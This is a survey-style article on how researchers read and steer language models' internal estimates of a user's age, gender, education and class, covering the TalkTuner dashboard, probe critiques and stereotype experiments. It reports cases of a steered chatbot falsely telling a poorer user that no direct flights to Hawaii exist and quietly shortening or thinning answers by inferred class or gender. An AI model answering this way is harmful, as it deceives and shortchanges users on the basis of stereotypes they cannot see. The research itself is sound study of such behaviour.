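# Steering internal representations of inferred user attributes and intentions in language models

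## Reading and editing a model's picture of its user

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and a chatbot is a language model trained further to answer people. During a conversation, a chatbot infers a fair amount about its user, including roughly how old they are, how well they know the subject, whether they have money to spend, and what they are trying to do. The *user model* is the language model's internal representation of its user. It may be wrong, and the user normally never sees it. Since about 2024, several research groups have tried to find user models among the numbers that a language model computes, change those numbers while it runs, and check whether its answers change as well.

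### Why a chatbot guesses who is typing

A model's guess about its user's gender is visible in Portuguese, because a speaker usually has to choose a grammatical gender for the person they are addressing. In 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas, a native speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. The Berkman Klein Center's *black box* (2025) recounts that Viégas and her longtime collaborator Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the system had an internal model of gender.

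In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) guessed that the mention of a dress had flipped some internal feature from male to female. They added that the switch in the model's output is hardly surprising in itself, because any system that tracks the statistics of its training text closely enough would make it, even a huge table of which words tend to follow which. The anecdote therefore leaves open whether the model has a user model, and finding out requires looking inside the network.

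There is a general reason to expect one, though. Text comes from authors, and authors differ in what they are likely to write next. Let *a* stand for a kind of author and x₁ … xₙ for the words so far. By ordinary probability theory,

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ) = Σₐ p(a | x₁ … xₙ) × p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ, a)

The first factor under the sum is an estimate of who is writing, given the text, and the second is a prediction of how that sort of writer would continue. A network need not compute the two separately, but to predict well it must approximate the sum, and keeping a running estimate of the author is an efficient way to do that. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) similarly argues that predicting text leads models to infer, partially and some of the time, the beliefs and goals of whoever produced it.

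Some of this is clearly useful. A chatbot should explain gravity differently to an eight-year-old and a physics postgraduate. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 project from the MATS research programme, provided that example and some of the early evidence. The experimenters gave GPT-3.5, a model from the first generation of ChatGPT, about 300 words of essay text from each of several hundred dating profiles written in 2012. They asked it for the author's gender, sexuality, education, ethnicity and age, and compared its guesses with what the profiles recorded. The baseline guesses were based only on how common each answer is in the population. The table shows Brier scores, which penalise confident mistakes and run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

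| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (30 and under, or over) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

GPT-3.5 did well on gender, education and ethnicity. On sexuality it did worse than a baseline that can score 93% by always giving the most common answer. On age, it was right more often than the baseline but had a slightly worse Brier score, which means that it was overconfident when it was wrong. Removing every profile with words that reveal the author's gender lowered gender accuracy only from 90% to 88%, so the model was evidently using *cues*, things in a text that suggest an attribute without stating it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023)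 had already reported accuracies of up to 85% on real Reddit profiles, for attributes that included location and income.

The results in *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) are now historical. Given single texts and no web access, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. Much of this is recognition, since accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing a model was trained on. Claude Opus 5.5 identifies the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reports not knowing at all.

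Models can still guess badly wrong about strangers. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked which writer wrote each one. The 17-year-old had written formally and hedged a lot. Claude Fable 5 identified that writer's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials. DeepSeek V4 did so in 4 of 42, though its stated confidence averaged 88% across the task. Error rates on three texts that run against stereotype don't generalize to other writing, but the results show that a confident estimate may be wrong.

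### The person, the estimate and the answer

Lee's teenager also helps to distinguish some easily confused concepts. The writer's *true attribute* is an age of 17. The model's *estimate* is its internal representation of the writer's age, which might correspond to someone in their late twenties. An answer can also *presuppose* an attribute. If the same student asks a chatbot how to be happier and it suggests taking a week's leave from the office, that advice presupposes a working adult. Researchers obtain a model's *revealed belief* by asking it follow-up questions and working out which user attribute its answers presuppose.

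The estimate and the presupposition can differ. A model could estimate someone's age accurately and not use it, as it should if the question is about the boiling point of water. It could also give an answer that presupposes something it never estimated. Masculine is the default gender in Portuguese grammar, so a masculine form of address might reflect only that default. The suit is better evidence that ChatGPT took Viégas for a man. When a model infers an unstated attribute and changes its answer because of it, this is called *implicit personalization*.

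A user model also differs from the written profile that some chatbots keep. ChatGPT's memory feature stores notes about a user in plain text, which the user can review and delete. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 of these notes from people who had donated their data. ChatGPT had made 96% of them without any detectable request, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. The model's internal estimate of a user isn't stored as text that the user can read, and the model can form it again from the next message even after the user has deleted every note.

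### Activations and directions

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it processes them through a stack of *layers*. An *activation* is the list of numbers that it computes at one layer and one token. The list can have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total that passes between layers as the *residual stream*. It begins with the token's embedding *e*, the list of numbers that the model looks up for that token, and each layer reads the total and adds its own output *o*:

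h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

Here *h* is the activation after layer ℓ. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. This makes editing practical, because an experimenter can add a vector to the residual stream at layer 20, just as the layers do, and every later layer can use the result.

The working assumption in most of this research is that an attribute corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activations, so that moving one way along it means, say, an older user and moving the other way a younger one. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict an attribute from activations. It has a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and computes

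score = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A score above zero counts as one class and a score below zero as the other. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), for example, the probes read traits such as appetite for risk at layer 48 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, because they predicted best there in a search over the layers.

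The probe's weights give a direction. Subtracting the average activation for the source class from the average for the target class also gives one, and *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) applies this simpler method to user attributes. The choice between the two methods may not matter much. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of finding a direction for positive and negative sentiment in the first layer of the small model GPT-2. The probe's direction and the difference of averages had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

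*Steering* adds such a direction to the activations while the model runs, with the prompt unchanged. If v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h + λv̂

The added quantity is the *steering vector*, and λ is the *steering strength*, which can be negative to push the other way. *Directional ablation* removes from an activation its component along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

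For example, suppose the activation is h = (2, 1) and the unit vector for "older user" is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h onto v̂ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is the probe's output without its constant term. Steering with strength 3 adds 3v̂ = (1.8, 2.4) and gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. Ablation subtracts 2v̂ = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0.

Suppose the same model represents wealth along the direction (1, 0). Steering towards "older" raises the wealth reading from 2 to 3.8 because the two directions are not perpendicular. A change in attributes other than the one the edit was meant to change is called *leakage*. A *random-direction control* applies an edit of the same size in a random direction. If this changes the model's answers just as much, the original edit was merely a disturbance. To illustrate an edit in an unrelated direction, I picked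 a perpendicular one by hand: adding 3 × (0.8, −0.6) to h gives (4.4, −0.8) and leaves the age reading at exactly 2. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to any given one.

Tigges and colleagues tried these operations on a real model, using the sentiment of film reviews. They let the model continue a rave review while they added more and more of the negative-sentiment direction. The continuations grew steadily more hostile and stayed fairly coherent. They also tried replacing the component along the sentiment direction with its value from a review of the opposite sentiment. With the difference of averages as the direction, this flipped the model's verdict on 82% of simple made-up reviews and 17% of real ones, compared with 0% and 0.6% for a random direction. Tigges and colleagues worry that any kind of steering, if strong enough, takes activations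 outside the range the model meets in normal use, where we may learn little from its behaviour.

### Why edit activations and not the prompt

A much easier way to try to change a model's picture of its user is to describe the user in the prompt. Adding "The user is ten years old" makes the answers simpler, but the result is hard to interpret. The model may have revised its estimate of the user's age and adapted to it, or it may have treated the sentence as a request for simple language, as its training in following instructions would lead one to expect. Intentions are even harder to test this way, because "the user wants X" is barely distinguishable from "give the user X", which a model can obey without any change in its picture of the user.

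An activation edit leaves the prompt unchanged, so the edited activations cause any systematic difference from the unedited model's answers. But the difference doesn't show what those activations represent. A vector that simply made prose plainer, and had nothing to do with the user's age, would also produce plainer answers to the same prompt.

For this reason it is important to distinguish the model's picture of the user from the assistant's own style and personality. Viégas and Wattenberg make this distinction in their 2023 essay, which calls the network's model of the user the User Model and its model of itself the System Model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) steered the persona the model adopts, rather than its picture of the user. They recorded average activations while three models played many characters, then subtracted the average over the characters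 from the average for the default assistant. Steering away from the assistant end of the resulting direction made the models more likely to take on other identities, and strong steering often gave them a mystical, theatrical voice.

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the border between editing a model's picture of its user and editing its answers. In the paper's example, a user on a low income asks for restaurants, adds that she wants to treat herself, and gets a list of Michelin-starred places. The paper's steering vectors can shift the recommendations towards cheaper restaurants. But the vectors were built by contrasting answers written to suit people with opposite preferences, so they act on the preferences that answers express. The model might recommend an affordable restaurant while still representing the woman as rich. An experiment on the model's picture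 of the user needs a direction derived from differences between users, and a check that the edit has not just changed the assistant's manner. The user's state and the assistant's manner can interact, since Lu and colleagues found that emotionally vulnerable users tend to draw models away from their usual persona.

### What an experiment has to show

A study that claims to have edited a user model, and to have changed behaviour by doing so, has to establish the following:

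1. The estimate can be read from the model's activations.
2. The edit moves the estimate.
3. The model's behaviour follows.

(Whether an edit that meets all of these amounts to a changed *belief* is a further question.)

Andreas tested this on a small scale. He imagined an encyclopedia whose authors either believe one set of propositions, believe another, or believe everything in both. He trained a small network on 10,000 documents from this encyclopedia, with no labels for the authors. A linear classifier could then recover the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. He had little need to check separately that the intervention changed the network's estimate of the author, because he set the state directly.

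Each step is harder in a real chatbot. When reading an attribute, a probe can score well because the user's words give the attribute away, even if the model has not combined them into a picture of the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows this with the conversations used for the best-known probes of user attributes, those of Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024). A classifier that used only short runs of words and letters, with no language model, reached accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the probes. Probe accuracy on such data therefore cannot establish that the model has a picture of its user, though it may still have one.

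Paired sentences can help show whether a probe tracks the user or just the words in the prompt. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) compare "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeat the comparison for brands from Kia upwards. Both sentences name the same luxury brand, but only the first is evidence that the user is wealthy, so a probe that tracks the user should respond to them differently. Viégas and Wattenberg take their results as a sign that their probe does track the user.

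The second requirement is easy to misjudge, as the toy example shows. Steering with strength 3 raised the reading from 2 to 5, but arithmetic guarantees that rise for any list of numbers, meaningful or not. Learning whether the *model's* estimate has moved requires other evidence, such as a reading at later layers, a probe trained on separate data, or the model's own answers to questions about the user.

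If adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it; if removing the direction eliminates the behaviour, the direction is necessary, at least in the cases tested. Later layers can write a removed component back into the residual stream, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies response modes, not user models, ablated one direction at all 80 layers of its model. Most of the behaviour under study disappeared. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour survived. Almost any interference will change what a model writes, so a different text after an edit is weak evidence unless the difference is of the predicted kind and larger than a random edit produces.

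## The Harvard dashboard: editing inferred age, gender, education and class

Viégas and Wattenberg's question about the suit and the dress led to a working system in 2024, when they, Yida Chen and other colleagues at Harvard released TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard beside the conversation. The dashboard shows the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence for each, and updates after every turn. Casual remarks can change the estimates. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, gives the example that mentioning a transistor radio might be enough for the model to classify the user as an "older adult". A user who disagrees with an estimate, or is curious, can set an attribute by hand and ask for the answer again. The software then steers the model's activations and leaves the text of the conversation unchanged.

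The dashboard runs on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released for public download in 2023. It is small and dated by 2026 standards, but the group needed a model whose activations it could read and edit.

### Reading probes and control probes

Training a probe requires conversations with users whose attributes are known, and few real ones are available. The group therefore generated 13,900 synthetic conversations by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-play users from each category talking to an assistant. There were four categories for age (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), three for education (from some schooling to college and beyond), three for socioeconomic status (lower, middle and upper) and two for gender (male and female).

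The data originally included non-binary users too. *What Kind of User Are You?*, the 2025 follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, explains that the group removed this category after finding numerous problems in the conversations and the resulting classifiers, such as a conflation of non-binary identity with sexual orientation. The data for the remaining labels was generated the same way, though. In a conversation labelled "upper class", a language model plays an upper-class person, so the text contains whatever that model associates with such people.

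The group trained two sets of linear probes on these conversations. The *reading probes* use the activation at the end of a line added after the conversation to prompt the model to name the attribute. The *control probes* use the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the model begins its answer. The reading probes were more accurate, at 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the attribute, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 for the control probes. But the control probes worked better when the group used the probes' weights to steer the model.

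The difference in position may explain this. After a line like "I think the age of this user is", the model has to produce a word for an age, so a direction that separates the classes at that point may be closely tied to the choice of that word. At the end of an ordinary message, the model is preparing to recommend a holiday or explain a tax form. If the user's age is going to affect that answer, it has to be present in a form that the rest of the computation can use. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

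There is also a general reason why accuracy is a poor guide to steering. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 0 for a younger user and 2 for an older one, plus noise that varies between conversations. The second is the same noise. If the noise is 5, the younger user gives (5, 5) and the older user (7, 5). The best probe has weights (1, −1), so it subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves exactly 0 or 2.

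Steering the younger user's activation along those weights until the probe's score reaches 2 gives (6, 4). The probe gives this the same score as an older user's activation, but an older user doesn't produce it. The edit has lowered the second entry, which doesn't differ between the two kinds of user, and has moved the first only half as far as it should. Adding (2, 0) would have been right, but the direction (1, 0) would make a worse probe because it leaves the noise in. Reading and control probes both have this weakness, so it can't by itself explain the gap between them, but it shows why we shouldn't expect the direction that best predicts an attribute to be the best one for steering.

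### Thirty questions for each attribute

The main test of steering used 30 questions for each of the four attributes. The group generated answers while steering the model towards a particular kind of user, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers fitted that user. Depending on the attribute, steering succeeded on 28 to 30 questions (0.93 to 1.00) with the control probes and on 24 to 28 (0.80 to 0.93) with the reading probes.

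These success rates are high, but the test was small. Even 30 successes out of 30 are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 90%, and for any single attribute the probe sets' results differ by only a few questions. An answer counts as suitable for a woman, for example, if GPT-4 associates it with women, so a success may mean that the steered model and GPT-4 share a stereotype. That is still evidence that the edit worked, since a model that represented its user as a woman might well answer in a stereotyped way, but it doesn't show that the answers would suit actual women better.

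This test used steering with the reading probes as its comparison. That helps in choosing between probes, but it isn't a random-direction control, because both sets of directions predict the attribute. Two other results partly make up for the lack of one. First, the answers suited a child under one setting and a pensioner under another, which a random disturbance would have no tendency to produce. Second, increasing the steering strength along the upper-class direction made Llama-2-Chat recommend progressively more expensive New York apartments and cars. Random noise might scramble the recommendations, but it would be unlikely to raise the prices steadily.

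A random-direction control would be most useful for the study's most troubling example. When a user asks how to travel to Hawaii and the user's socioeconomic status is set to low, the chatbot replies that no direct flights exist.

The edit could plausibly lead to this answer because it moves the model's estimate towards a poorer user, and poorer travellers are more likely to take cheap connecting flights. A considerate travel agent might suggest such flights for the same reason. But direct flights to Hawaii do exist, and an agent who denied this because the customer looked poor would be deceiving them, with no way for the customer to notice. If the agent only recommended a cheaper flight, the customer could still ask about direct ones, but a customer who is told that none exist has no reason to ask.

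It is unclear how much the change to the user model caused the false answer. Llama-2-Chat also makes mistakes about flights without any edit, and a strong edit in any direction might make it worse at recalling facts. Asking the same question under random edits of equal size would show how often that happens. A person who only hinted at having little money might not get the same reply, because the edit may push the model's estimate much further than any natural hint would.

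### Nineteen people try the dashboard

The group then let 19 people use the system. The dashboard became more accurate as the conversations went on, and after six turns it was right about a participant's age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them at all, or that it was so accurate.

The 78% accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Weaver describes the participants as students. If they were all adult students, a dashboard that always displayed "adult" and "college" and chose gender at random would be right about 83% of the time, because it would always be right on two attributes and right half the time on the third. The rise in accuracy over successive turns is better evidence that the probes were responding to what people wrote.

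TalkTuner's estimates were less accurate for women. Participants also noticed that the chatbot gave less detailed answers when it inferred that the user was a woman rather than a man.

Other participants found similar changes when they adjusted the controls. One was planning a trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip when the socioeconomic setting was low. As with Hawaii, the user had not asked for this, and the chatbot did not mention it. Someone with less money may well prefer a shorter holiday, but they may also have saved for years for the full one. A single case like this is weaker evidence than the 30-question test, because a chatbot can produce a different itinerary just by generating the answer again. Still, a user would be unlikely to notice such a change without seeing both versions.

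Participants tended to trust the chatbot when the dashboard's estimates of them were accurate, but discovering stereotyped behaviour often undermined their trust. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it again. One participant pointed out that a poor person might find it uncomfortable to have to set their own status to "low", which is a problem for the idea that users should correct their own profiles. Weaver reports that some attendees at a 2025 workshop on the system objected that certain probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that one proposal was to replace synthetic conversations with real ones.

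### How much the wording gives away

The synthetic conversations are also the target of the most serious criticism of the study, the finding in *How High Is 0.6?* that short runs of words and letters predict the attributes about as well as the probes do. Pranjal Garg, who published this reanalysis in October 2026, calls the accuracy available from wording alone a *floor*. The table compares it with the probes for each attribute:

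| Attribute | Chance | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording only, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

All four reading probes are within the floor's margin of error, and all four control probes score slightly below it. The paper calls the distance between the floor and the best possible score the *headroom*, and measures how much of it a probe recovers:

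share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the ceiling at 1, the reading probe for gender recovers (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, of the possible improvement over wording alone. That quarter is only two percentage points of accuracy. When the wording already reveals nearly everything, a probe has almost no room to show that the model has inferred anything further.

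A classifier that used only the wording of the user's turns did as well as one that used the whole conversation, so it was not relying on the assistant's replies. Some of what it learned was still specific to the model that wrote the conversations. Gender was predictable from wording with 95% accuracy in GPT-3.5's conversations and 77% in Llama-2-Chat's, but a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's scored only 76%. The reanalysis includes no probe scores for this harder test, so it doesn't show whether the probes would have generalized better than the wording classifier.

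A language model has to infer a user's attributes from their wording, just as a human reader infers someone's age from a mention of grandchildren. But a probe for age could score just as well if the model had only kept the word "grandchildren" in its activations, without inferring the user's age.

The same reanalysis found that probes can outperform a wording classifier at predicting whether a statement is true. When both were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations between Spanish and English, the probes were right 97% of the time and the wording classifier 49%, which is chance. An equivalent test for user attributes would use conversations whose vocabulary doesn't separate the classes.

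The nearest thing in the Harvard group's own work comes from Chen and colleagues, whose follow-up study tried probes trained on synthetic conversations on comments by real Reddit users. Without any further training, the probes matched the users' self-reported gender with 89.5% accuracy. This makes it unlikely that they had learned only the habits of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. But there is no wording floor for the Reddit comments, so some of the same vocabulary may still have done the work. (Later research found that probes trained on stated attributes can fail on natural conversations.)

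The criticism applies to the accuracy evidence but not to the interventions, since a count of words and letters has no direction in the model's activations and can't be used to change an answer. The control probes predicted user attributes no better than the word counts did, but steering with them produced the intended kind of answer in at least 28 cases out of 30. Llama-2-Chat evidently computes something along these directions that affects how it answers.

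But the criticism makes it less clear what that something is. If upper-class users in the training conversations talk about yachts and wine, then the difference between the model's activations for them and for other users will partly be a difference between topics. Adding that difference to the activations might make expensive things more likely to come up in an answer, regardless of the class the model infers. The rise in car prices could come from either a richer inferred user or a conversation with more luxury in it. The Rolls-Royce sentences from the previous section address this problem for reading attributes, by comparing an owner with someone who knows an owner. A steering experiment could do the same by deriving its direction only from pairs of conversations that mention the same things.

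### Tracing an effect through the user model

So far the evidence for steering comes from one model. Chen and colleagues extended the work to several open models in 2025 and found directions for the same four attributes in all of them. They also tried to show, using *causal mediation analysis*, that cues about the user change a model's estimate of the user, which in turn changes its answer.

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. Suppose a drug affects a disease but also causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, and a researcher may want to measure each. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with a component of the network in the role of the aspirin.

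Their example starts with the words "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. If "nurse" becomes "man", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. The question is how much of this change runs through a particular neuron. Write y(a, b) for the ratio when the prompt contains the word *a* and the neuron has the value that it would have had with the word *b*. Then:

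total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the word "nurse" in the prompt but sets the neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the word to "man" and holds the neuron at its "nurse" value. Researchers can measure these effects directly because a language model can process the same sentence under every condition. In medicine, they have to estimate them from groups, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Vig and colleagues found that much of the gender effect in their models ran through relatively few components, and that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the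 total, which is surprising for a nonlinear network.

The Harvard group tested whether a user's attributes affect a chatbot's answers through the user model, its internal representation of the user. The researchers first used linear probes to measure how the attributes affect the language model's activations. They also removed single words from the user's input to see how much each word changed the probes' readings. Then they steered the user model while the language models answered 120 requests, and compared the results with answers to prompts that stated the attribute. Chen and colleagues report that steering and stating the attribute had the same effects on the answers, and that the user model causally affected the answers in every language model they tested.

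The match with stated attributes suggests that steering puts the model into something like the state it enters when it learns about the user in the ordinary way, and that the edited answers are not an artifact of the intervention. But telling the model "the user is a child" may amount to a request for simple language, and so may an edit with the same effect.

This design differs from the one for the nurse in a more important way. Measuring the indirect effect involves setting the component to the value it would naturally have had with a different word, whereas steering pushes the activations along a direction by an amount the experimenter chooses. Showing that cues move the estimate, and that moving the estimate changes answers, establishes that a path through the user model exists, but not how much of a cue's normal influence takes that path. A mention of retirement might change a chatbot's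 advice mainly because retirement is relevant to the question, with the estimate of the user's age adding little. To find out, an experimenter would need to measure the equivalent of the direct effect, by changing the cue while holding the user model at its old value and seeing how much of the change in the answer remains.

Even then, the result would depend on the edit changing only the user model. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) compared the leading methods on *completeness*, how thoroughly an edit changes its target property, and *selectivity*, how well it leaves other properties unchanged. Every method showed a tradeoff between the two. The paper combines them in a harmonic mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when the two values differ, so an edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 would score 0.64 rather than 0.70. Non-linear edits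 almost always scored higher than linear ones such as those in TalkTuner.

Selectivity is a particular concern with demographic attributes because they are correlated. People with more education tend to earn more, and a language model role-playing a wealthy user will probably make that user sound educated. A direction for class may therefore also partly represent education. GPT-4's judgment that an answer suits an upper-class user wouldn't reveal this, because it concerns only the attribute the experimenter meant to change.

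### Age in a smaller model

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested whether a model that represents its user's age can also report it when asked. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters and 28 layers. The study used 600 of the Harvard group's GPT-3.5 conversations about age, added the line "I think the age of this user is" to each, and trained probes at the last token.

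Some of the probes reached 95% accuracy. By itself this shows little, since wording alone predicts age with 98% accuracy in the group's GPT-3.5 conversations. The study's more interesting experiments used 96 new conversations in which a user of one age group wrote two messages and a user of another wrote the next three. In half of these the change was announced, as when a child explains that it's bedtime and his mother is taking over the computer. In the other half the user changed without notice. In one of these, a child asked about a teddy bear and the next user drafted a memo about third-quarter deadlines.

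When a change of user was announced in the conversation, the probe's reading switched almost at once. Without an announcement, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group. The probe therefore doesn't just keep reporting the first user's age group. It registered changes to an adolescent immediately in every conversation, but a probe that leaned towards "adolescent" when uncertain would do the same. Consistent with that bias, in one of the conversations that the author examined closely, the probe still read "adolescent" well after an adult had taken over from a child.

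Steering had a mixed effect on the answers. The author added the age directions at layer 20 and asked for books or films. The model suggested *The Hobbit* for a "child" and *The Art of War* and *The Alchemist* for an "older adult". It recommended *The Art of Computer Programming*, Donald Knuth's demanding textbook, to adolescents and adults. Steering hardly changed the financial advice, even if it did make the model infer that the user was a child. The model told both the "child" and the "older adult", in slightly different words, to automate savings and investments and to pay off high-interest debt first.

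The author then asked the model directly whether the user was a child, adolescent, adult or older adult. The model overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the user's age. In a second version, each age group had a random six-character code word, and the model had to include the right one in its reply. It did badly at this too, and again did best with children.

The author thinks the model has latent knowledge of the user's age that it struggles to retrieve. In the first version, the order of the options could also explain the result. "Child" comes first in the list, and when a reply mentioned several age groups, the author counted the first. A small model that repeats the options, or favours the first one, would therefore appear to believe that everyone is a child. Moving the question to the start of the conversation made no difference, but this left the options in the same order. Following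 instructions about code words is also hard for a model of this size, so failing at it is weak evidence of what the model represents.

Steering the activations towards the user's true age group made the model name the right group and produce the right code word more often. Steering away from the true group made its code words less accurate. So the direction that the probes found affects what the model says about its user, as well as how it answers. Raising the probability of the word "adult" would not be enough to explain the code word results, because the model still has to get from an age group to an arbitrary string.

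The author describes this as unlocking latent knowledge. But the experimenter knew the right answer and steered towards it, so the edit may have supplied the age the model reported. Steering towards a wrong age group would help separate the two explanations. If the model reported the wrong age just as readily, its reports were following the edit, and the improvement in the original experiment wouldn't show that the model had retrieved anything it already knew.

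## Demographic cues: correcting or removing what the model infers

The Harvard group's synthetic conversations convey user attributes largely through stereotypes, so probes trained on them can't show whether a model treats a stereotyped hobby differently from a plain statement like "I'm a man". In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote conversations that separate these two kinds of cue. They also tested whether steering could correct the model's estimate when stereotypes had shifted it away from what users had said about themselves.

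### Users who contradict a stereotype

The researchers collected 404 stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, mostly from social science articles. Miso soup, for example, is associated with Asian users, beer with men and going to the mall with teenagers. A few items, such as bread and watching movies, are neutral. Each item goes into a fixed sentence ("I often eat ___, it's my favorite food"), so messages about miso soup and bread differ only in the food named.

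Each of the 14,000 conversations opens with an introduction and continues for six more rounds. The introduction either states an attribute ("Hello, I'm a 16-year-old") or states none ("Hello, how are you?"), and the later rounds contain either neutral or stereotyped items. In the most informative conversations, the stated attribute and the stereotypes conflict. For example, a user might introduce himself as a man and then ask about hobbies that people associate with women. The model would be wrong to infer that he is a woman, because he has already stated his gender.

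The experiment tested three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) on age, gender, race and income. Four measures tracked what each model inferred. The first was a set of linear probes trained only on the introductions, with an extra "no information" class for those that state nothing. The probes read the activation after the line "I think the race of this user is", as the dashboard's reading probes do. The second was *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word. If "Asian" has the lowest surprisal of the possible endings to that line, the model gives it the highest probability.

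The other two measures were questions. The direct one was "What is my race?" The indirect ones asked for something that depends on the attribute, such as a story about the user's favourite hobby, to measure the model's revealed belief. An answer counted towards a group only if it named that group and no other.

When users said nothing about themselves, stereotypes strongly affected the probes' results. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral items. Llama's figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked directly, so asking would rarely have revealed what the probes detected.

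The indirect questions did reveal an effect, but a strong probe reading was a poor guide to how much the answers would change. Llama named Asian people, and no other group, in 25.8% of its answers, while Gemma did so in only 0.2%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers counted by keyword, and Gemma sometimes mentions a fitting festival, such as Lunar New Year, without naming a group. The probes may also be unreliable this late in a conversation, since they were trained only on opening lines. After six rounds of neutral items, the age probes for Gemma and Llama read "child" at least 90% of the time.

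Stating an identity partly protected users from stereotyped inferences. Llama's inferences mostly matched what users had said, though its probe still classified the user as male in 38.6% of conversations where a woman discussed stereotypically male interests. Stereotyped cues influenced Gemma more. When users introduced themselves as white and then mentioned stereotypically Asian items, its probe classified them as Asian 68% of the time and white 32%. When answering indirect questions, Gemma also named the stereotyped gender instead of the stated one 8% to 26% of the time.

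### Steering back to the stated identity

To correct the estimate, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the model at ten layers while it answered the test questions, using the probe's weights for the group the user had named as the steering direction. They multiplied the weights by 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights are about a hundred times smaller. They chose these multipliers based on the quality of the text each model produced.

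Measured by surprisal, this worked for almost every combination of groups. The stated group usually became the most expected ending in over 90% of conversations, and often in all of them. The clearest failure was for non-binary users in Llama, where the stated gender was the most expected ending only 53% to 55% of the time. But surprisal is a lenient test here, because the probe's direction comes from the end of the same line and may mainly raise the probability of the matching word.

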